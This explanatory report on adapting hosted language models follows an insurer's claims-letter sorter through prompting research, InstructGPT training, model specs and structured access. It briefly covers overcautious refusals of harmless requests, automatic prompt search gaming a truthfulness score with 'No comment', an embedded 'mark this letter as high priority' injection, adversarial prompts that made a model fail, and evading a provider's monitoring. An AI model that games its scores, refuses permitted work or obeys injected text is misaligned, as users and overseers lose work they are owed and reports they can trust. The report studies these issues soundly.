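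Two months later, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, reported the same instability in models from 0.1 billion to 175 billion weights. With four examples in a good order, the full GPT-2 labelled more than 90 percent of film reviews correctly, about as well as models trained on over 60,000 reviews. In a bad order, it did no better than chance. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across orders on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

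Lu and colleagues found no pattern among the good orders, and a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy on the full GPT-2 and 51.6 percent on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of 0.05, which is practically zero. An insurer that had found the best order for one model would have had to search again whenever the provider replaced that model.

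On nine of the eleven tasks in the same paper, a model fine-tuned on the full training data beat the average result from the largest GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning scored 94.7 percent against GPT-3's 85.1 for sorting news by topic, and 97.4 against 72.1 for sorting questions by type. An insurer with thousands of sorted letters should have looked at this comparison first. Prompting with a few examples made most sense for people who had little data or didn't want to train a model. Testing prompts properly also cost money. Because of the API's price, Lu and colleagues tried only 24 combinations of examples and order on the largest GPT-3, compared with 120 on the smaller models.

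*Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of reordering the examples in a prompt with the effect of choosing different ones, and found that order still matters in newer models. It also found that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

### "Let's think step by step"

Researchers at Google had already shown that large models solve more arithmetic problems when the examples in the prompt include worked solutions, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written out its reasoning, they sent the whole text back with a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

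Adding one sentence to the prompt, which anyone with API access could do, made an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3 much more accurate at arithmetic word problems. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps, its accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a harder set, it rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. That was better than the 33 percent an earlier experiment reached by fine-tuning the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 for GSM8K, but worse than the 55 percent it reached when a second model checked the solutions.

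Kojima and colleagues also tried other wordings on MultiArith.

| Words added after the question | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Nothing | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

The prompt helps if it gets the model to start writing out steps. "First," does nearly as well as "Let's think step by step", while nonsense does not help. Yet "Let's think" does 21 points worse than the full sentence, which few people would have predicted.

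Step-by-step prompting helped small models little, and it lowered accuracy on a test of everyday common sense from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Such experiments can also mislead. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asks for the final answer, the plain prompt reached 54.3 percent without any reasoning, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from an unlucky choice of words in the baseline.

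### Automatic prompt search

If nobody can predict which wording will work, a computer can try many. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that does this, called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). Earlier methods tuned prompts by calculating how a small change in the input would affect the model's error, which requires access to the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that this was becoming less practical as models grew and moved behind APIs, so they designed APE to need only the model's outputs.

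For the insurer, APE would show a language model a few letters with the clerks' decisions and ask what instruction the clerks had been following. It would collect about 50 different instructions this way and test each one on a small batch of letters. It would then test the better ones on more letters and choose the one with the highest score. In symbols, APE looks for the instruction ρ that maximises E[f(ρ, Q, A)], where Q is a letter, A is the clerk's decision, f is the score for the model's answer and E is the average over all letters.

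Zhou and colleagues found that APE's instructions equalled or beat human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks they tested, such as forming plurals, and on 17 of 21 harder tasks. APE also found a longer version of the step-by-step sentence, which added that the purpose was to be sure of the right answer. This version raised accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7 to 82.0 percent.

The search maximises whatever score its user supplies. When Zhou and colleagues scored answers for truthfulness, APE found instructions that made the model answer "No comment", which is never false. The insurer could make a similar mistake by scoring instructions only on accuracy. If only three letters in a hundred are urgent, an instruction that never produces "high" can be 97 percent accurate.

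*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) went further and automated the writing of prompts, comparing hand-written prompts to classifier weights set by hand. A DSPy user declares the task's inputs and outputs, for instance "letter -> priority", and supplies some examples and a way to score the results. A program called a compiler then runs the task on the example letters, keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and puts them in the prompt as worked examples, including any reasoning the model wrote. In two case studies, compiling raised GPT-3.5's score from 33 to 82 percent on mathematical word problems and from 32 to 46 percent on questions that need several documents. If the insurer changes model, it compiles again, so it maintains its sorted letters and scoring rule rather than a prompt.

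The best-known recent method is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to learn from written feedback as well as scores. Here is how it would work on the letters.

1. Start with a simple prompt and set some sorted letters aside for choosing between versions.
2. Run the prompt on a small batch of other letters. Record the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any comments, such as a clerk's note that water near wiring always counts as high.
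3. Show all of this to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores better than the old one, test it on the letters set aside and add it to the pool.
5. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one letter, favouring those that do best on many. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The last step keeps the search from refining only one mediocre idea. A prompt that is poor overall may be the only one that handles letters about subsidence. On four tasks, choosing prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the current best prompt.

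Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. They used a common variant called GRPO to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO (weights) | GEPA (prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
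| Following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did best where the model needed instructions about its role in a larger procedure. For questions that need several documents, the starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to produce a query. GEPA's version instructed the model to look for whatever the first search had missed, and included examples. A careful person might have written much of that at the outset, so the comparison probably slightly overstates the benefit of automatic search. On competition mathematics, where the model presumably lacked skill rather than instructions, changing the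 weights worked better. The whole comparison with reinforcement learning used one small model.

GEPA's second set of results matters more to customers of hosted models. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI serves through its API, from 53.0 to 65.2 without access to the weights.

Other researchers have since had mixed results with GEPA. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, while a hand-written prompt gained two points, which could have been chance. Part of GEPA's improvement came from spelling out the expected answer format, which turned near misses into exact matches. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the base model for a varied set of reasoning problems and tended to memorise details of its training examples. In *Mitigating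 Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers used GEPA to try to make a model endorse people's actions about as often as humans do. After about 8,000 scored attempts, it had found no prompt better than the original.

The insurer should therefore run such a search because it is cheap, though it may find nothing. It should also have somebody read the result. In an exercise for *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, automatic search followed by human revision worked better than either on its own. Researchers have also begun to train models to write prompts for other models. *RLPE* (2026) describes doing this with reinforcement learning on a small open-weight model.

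### The prompt engineer

For a few months in 2023, writing prompts looked like a profession. Fortune (2023) found "prompt engineer" posts paying up to $335,000 a year, often open to people who couldn't code. It quoted Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, as saying, "The hottest new programming language is English." On the job site Indeed, searches for the role rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell back to between 20 and 30, according to Wall Street Journal figures that People Matters reported.

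There may never have been many prompt engineering jobs. TechSpot reports that, according to Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava, employers rarely used the title and usually made prompting part of another role, such as machine learning engineer. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, cited in Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*, prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among the new roles their companies were considering. In May 2025, *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025) described prompting as a skill that everyone needed.

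The well-known tricks were also becoming less dependable. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), researchers added the step-by-step sentence to questions for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it after the answer. When the researchers explicitly told it to give reasons first, its answers matched people's judgments less well than without any reasoning.

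Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested common prompting advice. Being polite to a model and restricting the form of its answer each improved answers to some questions and worsened answers to others, and they could not tell in advance which would happen. They also found that a model's score depends heavily on what counts as passing. If the insurer runs the same letter ten times and gets "high" seven times, the model passes if the standard is a majority of runs but fails if it is all ten.

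General recipes are weak, but wording still matters. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task or hiding anything needed to solve it. The winning prompt mixed the normal instructions with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent. The model had mostly copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving its answer, so the distraction had affected how it reported answers and perhaps not how it did mathematics. A company that pastes long, untidy documents into its prompts could have a similar problem even if nobody is trying to make the model fail.

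*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt science, which looks for regularities that hold generally, from prompt engineering, which looks for whatever works with one model, task and dataset. The insurer needs only prompt engineering, so it can ignore most published tips as long as it tests each change on letters that its clerks have sorted.

### Context engineering

In 2025 many developers began to use the name "context engineering" for the broader job of deciding everything the model reads at each step, including documents, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. The idea was older, since OpenAI's classifications endpoint was already finding similar letters and adding them to the prompt in 2021, and DSPy had a module for looking up documents.

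The information in a prompt can matter more than the phrasing of the request. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write code for a new AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's capacity the code used. The average was 4.3 percent when the model had up to ten attempts per program and received error messages after each one. It rose to 16.3 percent when the system also looked up relevant passages in technical manuals. They then used GEPA to revise the prompt, drawing on manual passages selected according to the errors that came up. With a single prompt from that process, the model reached 26.9 percent without looking anything up, because the prompt already contained the information it needed.

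For the insurer, context engineering might mean fetching any earlier claims from the same address and the claimant's policy, which shows whether storm damage is covered. The software around the model can then reject a label that isn't on the list, send doubtful letters to a clerk, or ask a second model to review the first one's work. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes such a reviewer for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. The reviewer gives feedback on the agent's proposed calls. Using GEPA to improve the reviewer's prompt raised the two main scores from 91.0 to 92.5 percent and from 87.6 to 90.4 percent.

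Developers call the software around an agent a harness. It supplies the tools, manages the text the model sees and controls what happens to the output. The insurer can write its own harness or modify a published one without the provider's permission. As of 2026, much of the work of adapting hosted models goes into the harness, and less into wording prompts.

### Cost, secrecy and moving to another model

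A prompt is plain text, so the insurer can store it with the rest of its software, compare versions, and restore an old one within minutes if a new one works badly. A manager who has never programmed can read it and object to a rule. *PEDAL* (2026) proposes an archive for teaching and research prompts that gives each one a permanent identifier, a version history and test results. It also cites earlier research showing that ordinary users test their prompts haphazardly, so many of them probably miss some of the benefit of a format that is easy to test.

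But the model has to read the whole prompt again for every letter, and providers charge for each token it reads, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In *Reinforced Agent*, GEPA's better prompt was 1,599 tokens long, compared with 358 for the hand-written one. With a similar increase, an insurer handling 500 letters a day would pay for about 620,000 more tokens a day. Fine-tuning can put some of those instructions into the weights, but it also costs money.

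The provider's computers also receive everything in the prompt. If the insurer explains in its instructions which phrases make it suspect fraud, the provider receives that explanation, along with each claimant's letter and any policy documents the harness has attached. A contract can restrict what the provider does with this material.

Whether a prompt still works on a different model depends on what the prompt contains. Branwen warned early on that prompts do not transfer, and gave an example from AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Two critics had used the game to collect questions that GPT-3 supposedly could not answer. When another researcher put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them. Lu and colleagues' orderings of prompt examples did not transfer either, even between sizes of the same model.

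Agrawal and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with written instructions. They took prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts that GEPA developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This makes sense if most of the text describes the task. The rule that water near wiring is high priority also holds for another model, whereas a lucky order of examples depends on one model's quirks. If the insurer changed models, it could expect to keep its definitions but redo the fine adjustments, and it could use its sorted letters to measure how much accuracy it had lost.

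The harness may be harder to move. In May, as OpenAI was winding down fine-tuning, Breunig wrote in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) that the large AI companies were increasingly training their models to work with the companies' own harnesses. A model trained for thousands of hours with its maker's tools acquires habits that suit those tools, and a customer with a different harness has to write prompts to counteract them. His example was Mario Zechner, who had been struggling that week to get particular behaviour out of a hosted model in Pi, an open-source harness. Customers could once train such habits away with hosted fine-tuning. Without it, Breunig expected the leading models to become more like appliances than general platforms.

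One developer's bad week is weak evidence of a trend, and Breunig presents this as something that could happen if companies continue on the same course. He also grants that many businesses will gladly accept lock-in for better reliability. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would weaken the main advantage of prompts. An insurer that adopted a provider's harness because the provider's model worked best in it could still take its definitions of high, medium and low to a competitor, but it would have to rebuild the connections to its policy records, its checks and its routing of doubtful letters around the competitor's tools.

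## Instruction tuning from 2022: the provider adapts the model for every customer

The original GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, and each customer had to work around this with prompts. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI switched its API's default to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to do what a prompt asks. By changing the model's weights, OpenAI had done once, for everybody, much of the work that customers had been doing with prompts.

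Customers wrote many of the prompts used for instruction tuning. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), an early version of the instruction-tuned models had been available since January 2021 in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified people there that it could train further models on what they typed. It collected these prompts, filtered out personal details and kept at most 200 from any one user. It didn't use the text that finished applications sent through the API.

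### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage training process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for it through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they recognised sensitive text and how often their rankings agreed with the researchers'.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to 12,725 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, much as the insurer would fine-tune a model on its clerks' decisions. The contractors also wrote most of these prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. They based some on the uses that people had described when applying for the API.
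2. For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so the rankings provided a lot of comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model with 6 billion weights, which gives each answer a single score.
3. The model from the first stage answered 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI then adjusted the weights with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. No human rated anything at this stage.

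If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.73. The loss formula is the same as for BERT, so the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second.

In the third stage, a model trained only for a high score can start producing strange text that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty of β log(p_new/p_old) from the score, where p_new is the probability of the answer under the model in training and p_old is its probability under the first-stage model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3 points. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, because otherwise the model got worse at reading comprehension and translation. The mixing reduced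 these losses, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", but did not remove them all.

| Stage | Training prompts from contractors | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Written demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers therefore mostly determined what the model practised on, while contractors, following OpenAI's instructions, determined what counted as a good answer.

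All this took less than 2 percent of the computing OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI wrote that the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

### InstructGPT against a well-prompted GPT-3

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full GPT-3, so tuning affected their preferences more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

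To check whether GPT-3 only needed a better prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get it to follow instructions, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. This helped GPT-3 considerably, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. An hour spent on one general-purpose opening is a poor test of what a customer could achieve in weeks of work on a single task. However, OpenAI also ran the models on prompts that customers had designed for GPT-3, and the results were much the same.

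The judges had also produced the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it had learned their own preferences. OpenAI hired a second group that had played no part in training, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. This check was useful but narrow, because both groups came from the same two agencies.

Training on customers' prompts seems to have mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. Even the first-stage model, without reinforcement learning, did slightly better than both. The public collections were full of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers did with the API. Customers mostly wanted the model to write or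 come up with ideas.

The insurer can't conclude from these figures that InstructGPT would sort claims letters better than a fine-tuned BERT. Sorting text into categories accounted for 3.5 percent of customers' prompts, and nobody compared InstructGPT with a model that a customer had fine-tuned for one job. A more relevant result for the insurer is that InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time on tasks like summarising a supplied document, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

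OpenAI had made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following instructions, which helped whoever gave them, but the model was no less biased. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic output.

### Default tone and refusals

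When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, one instruction in a rating guide changed the answers that every customer received by default.

OpenAI still adjusts its models' defaults centrally. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in February 2026 it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more "measured and grounded" tone, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant use fewer bullet points. Both changes applied to the API as well as ChatGPT. They would hardly matter to an insurer whose software accepts only "high", "medium" or "low" from the model. If the insurer also used the model to draft letters to bereaved claimants, somebody would have to notice the change and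 perhaps rewrite the prompt.

The provider also came to decide which requests the model would refuse. During InstructGPT's training, contractors prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, so the model usually followed even harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted later models to refuse some of these, but thought customers would probably need to configure refusals because applications carry different risks. They also warned that a model might learn to refuse harmless requests. An insurer, for example, needs a model that will process claims letters describing arson, assaults and suicides.

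### Whose instructions come first

Once a model follows instructions, someone has to decide what it does when those instructions conflict. OpenAI published a first draft of its rules for this, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers (customers like the insurer) direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

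Since September 2025, the order of authority has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. OpenAI also assigns each of its own rules to one of these levels, which determines who can change the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the difference between hard rules and defaults.

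| OpenAI's rule | Level | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No help with making a bomb | Root or system | Nothing |
| Be truthful and objective | User | Override it by explicit instruction |
| Tone and style | Guideline | Override it by instruction, or implicitly through context |

Suppose the insurer runs a chatbot for policyholders and limits it to questions about claims. If a policyholder asks for a poem, the model should follow the insurer's instruction. The ranking also helps the letter-sorter when a claimant writes something like "mark this letter as high priority", because the Spec gives no authority by default to text that the model is only processing.

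These are targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind a revision, teach the wrong lesson or miss unusual cases. So the insurer should still test its sorter on a few letters that contain such instructions.

The October revision also moved the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level, so people can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may change little in practice. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in the same revision, so customers have less published text to consult when a model's tone changes.

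Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document's principles in training to criticise and revise its own answers, so that Anthropic doesn't depend solely on human ratings. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the new one, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment, but it keeps a few "hard constraints", such as never giving meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. Anthropic concedes that firm rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. An insurer that wants to know in advance whether Claude will discuss a suspicious fire would probably prefer a rule.

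The constitution calls customers "operators" and generally gives their instructions more weight than users' and less than Anthropic's. Operators can restrict Claude to certain subjects, change many of its defaults and decide how much users may change, but they can't turn it against users. For example, Claude should still tell people what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with being open even about the awkward point that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users.

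Customers have no vote on changes to OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and the company takes public feedback, but its staff approve the final text. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who has to approve changes.

### Training on customers' data

InstructGPT made customers' prompts valuable to OpenAI, but many customers disliked supplying them for training. McKay explains in *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* that OpenAI could train on API data by default until March 2023. From 1 March, under its *API data usage policies* (2023), the company would train on this data only if the customer opted in. It would normally delete the data after at most 30 days, during which it could check for misuse. The policy also covered files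 that customers uploaded for fine-tuning. TechCrunch's report, *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, presented the change as a response to complaints from developers and users.

Sam Altman gave a commercial reason for not training on API customers' data: "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*). People who used ChatGPT directly got weaker protection. From April 2023, they could withhold their conversations from training, but only by changing a setting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023).

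The rule for API customers was still in place in July 2026, when ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded it again. It also covers ChatGPT's business and education versions. A customer can volunteer its data for a single project or for the whole organisation, but OpenAI requires the customer to have the necessary permissions and to leave out anything sensitive or confidential, which rules out most claims letters.

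In 2021, the insurer's Playground prompts could have helped to shape the next model. Now, unless the insurer opts in, OpenAI has to learn what an insurer needs from someone else's data, so the insurer has more privacy but a little less influence over the model.

### Forty contractors and everyone else

Most customers benefited greatly from central tuning. A firm with three employees could not have recruited and screened 40 raters or collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI did it once and spread the cost over tens of thousands of developers, including those with no training data. The tuning also gave customers more control through prompts, because a model that follows instructions is easier to direct than one that continues documents. OpenAI later argued that such progress made fine-tuning unnecessary for many customers.

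Ouyang and colleagues describe much of what is wrong with this arrangement themselves. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Usually only one of them ranked a given set of answers, so the reward model often learned one person's opinion on a question that divided the group. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers were also an unrepresentative sample, because the API's waiting list had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that no model can suit everyone's preferences at once, and warn that serving models through an API can centralise power because the provider decides which uses to allow.

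An insurer using BERT could train the model on its own clerks' judgments, without any contractor's opinion of what makes a good answer. An insurer using a hosted model starts with the provider's idea of a good answer and writes instructions wherever it disagrees. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that different groups could adjust to their own values. The overridable defaults in the Model Spec partly allow this, although customers can override only the defaults they notice.

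This matters less for the letter-sorter, because the insurer can check its results against clerks' decisions. The insurer has no similar set of correct answers for how a chatbot should talk to a widow about her husband's policy, so it will probably keep whatever manner the provider chose.

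## Structured access: governing a model through its interface

OpenAI served GPT-3 through an API partly to make money and partly to limit misuse. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford turned this arrangement into a general proposal for deploying AI safely by controlling how users interact with it. The controls should prevent harmful use, whether deliberate or accidental, and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own version.

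The debate over GPT-2 had mostly been about which papers, code and weights a laboratory should publish. Shevlane thought this was too narrow, because a trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to sort letters or write essays. A laboratory that publishes the file gives away both, but one that hosts the model can let people use it without giving them the weights. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

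Some information about a model still leaks out through its interface. Shevlane compares this to a visitor from another planet, who could learn a little about how cars work just by driving one. Solaiman reports that people used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

Biology has a similar arrangement. Some laboratories print DNA to order, so customers get the DNA without getting the printer. The laboratories have to screen orders because a customer could use the DNA to make a weapon. Now that printers are becoming more common, some people want manufacturers to build locks into them.

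### Controls on use and on modification

Shevlane's "use controls" govern who can use a system, for what purpose, and what the system can do. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to offer diagnoses. The insurer would much prefer vetting, since a model trained without medical text would be bad at sorting letters about injuries.

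OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications was a procedural control. According to Shevlane, the company considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Google used both kinds of control for a facial recognition service, which recognises only certain celebrities and is open only to some customers.

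Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and anyone who has the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures. The developer can keep the weights, code and data private and defend its servers against theft. It also has to watch for model stealing, in which a customer trains a new model on the hosted model's answers. Limiting the number of requests makes this harder.

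Shevlane also considers protections for models that run on the user's own hardware, such as those in self-driving cars, which can't rely on an internet connection. One technique adds weights that have no effect unless someone changes them, in which case they ruin the model's performance. Another trains the model to work well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls this approach an "uphill struggle" and treats hosting as the standard form of structured access. That seems right, since a person with a local copy can attack its protections for as long as they like with nobody watching.

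A host can also revise its decisions after releasing a model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible. In a small example of how hosting helps, OpenAI could still revise its limit on the length of GPT-3's output after launch.

### Why withholding part of a model doesn't separate good uses from bad

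Shevlane calls the older approach selective disclosure. It works well for facts, since a government can, for example, reveal how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. But it works badly for know-how that has both good and bad applications. Users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything, and Shevlane sees no "sweet spot" in between.

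Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could then use the model without restriction. Shevlane grants that people who take this trouble may be more responsible on average, but this is a very crude way to select responsible users. The developer also can't take back what it has disclosed, or stop the recipients from passing it on.

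He puts GPT-2 in the same category. The smaller versions that OpenAI released first wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and nothing stopped people from fine-tuning them. The outside researchers who studied the larger models through a secure interface had something closer to structured access, but only for a few months.

Solaiman's scale of releases has a separate level for what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

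| Level | Example | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | At most an announcement and chosen samples |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | More of the system over a set period |
| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | A simple interface, usually input and output only |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | GPT-2 today | The weights, but perhaps not the training data |
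| Fully open | BLOOM | Weights, data, code and documentation |

Solaiman's scale combines the kind of access with its timing, so the same model appears on it twice. Shevlane's division is more useful for studying who controls adaptation, because developers give up the most control when they let people download a model instead of using it through an API. But his division groups Midjourney with GPT-3, even though outsiders could do much more with GPT-3.

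Solaiman treats vetting as a separate choice from hosting, since a developer can approve users one by one whether it hosts the model or lets them download it. Vetting is unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with one another. Hosting can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

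### A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions

OpenAI didn't want developers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but its documentation suggested that it would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. Shevlane shows how a developer could build one with a prompt template containing three questions and their answers. Two ask for the terms for the long side of a triangle and a whole number, and the answers are "hypotenuse" and "integer". The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot handles only mathematics.

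The developer's program adds the user's question below these examples, followed by the word "Answer:", and sends everything to the API. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it should answer a question about prime numbers and apologise when asked about football. The user never sees the template and can't change it.

The developer can change the prompt template, for example by deleting the apology after OpenAI has approved the application. But every prompt passes through OpenAI's computers, so the company could notice that the template had changed or that the chatbot had started discussing politics. It could then cut the developer off. If the developer were running a downloaded model instead, nobody else would know about these changes.

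The template is a weak control. Shevlane only hopes that the model will generalise from the examples, and a user might defeat them by presenting a political question as a sum. Combining the template with monitoring is stronger, because monitoring can catch what the template misses. But a provider sees only the text, not what happens to it afterwards, and a florist's request for a friendly email looks much like a swindler's. In a discussion of Shevlane's proposal that apc started on the Alignment Forum, a reader similarly argued that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour and that people with prohibited purposes have good reason to hide them.

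Monitoring also exposes honest customers' data, including the claimants' letters. Shevlane says privacy-preserving methods of monitoring exist but leaves the details to other work.

### Supervised modification, research access and a shared hub

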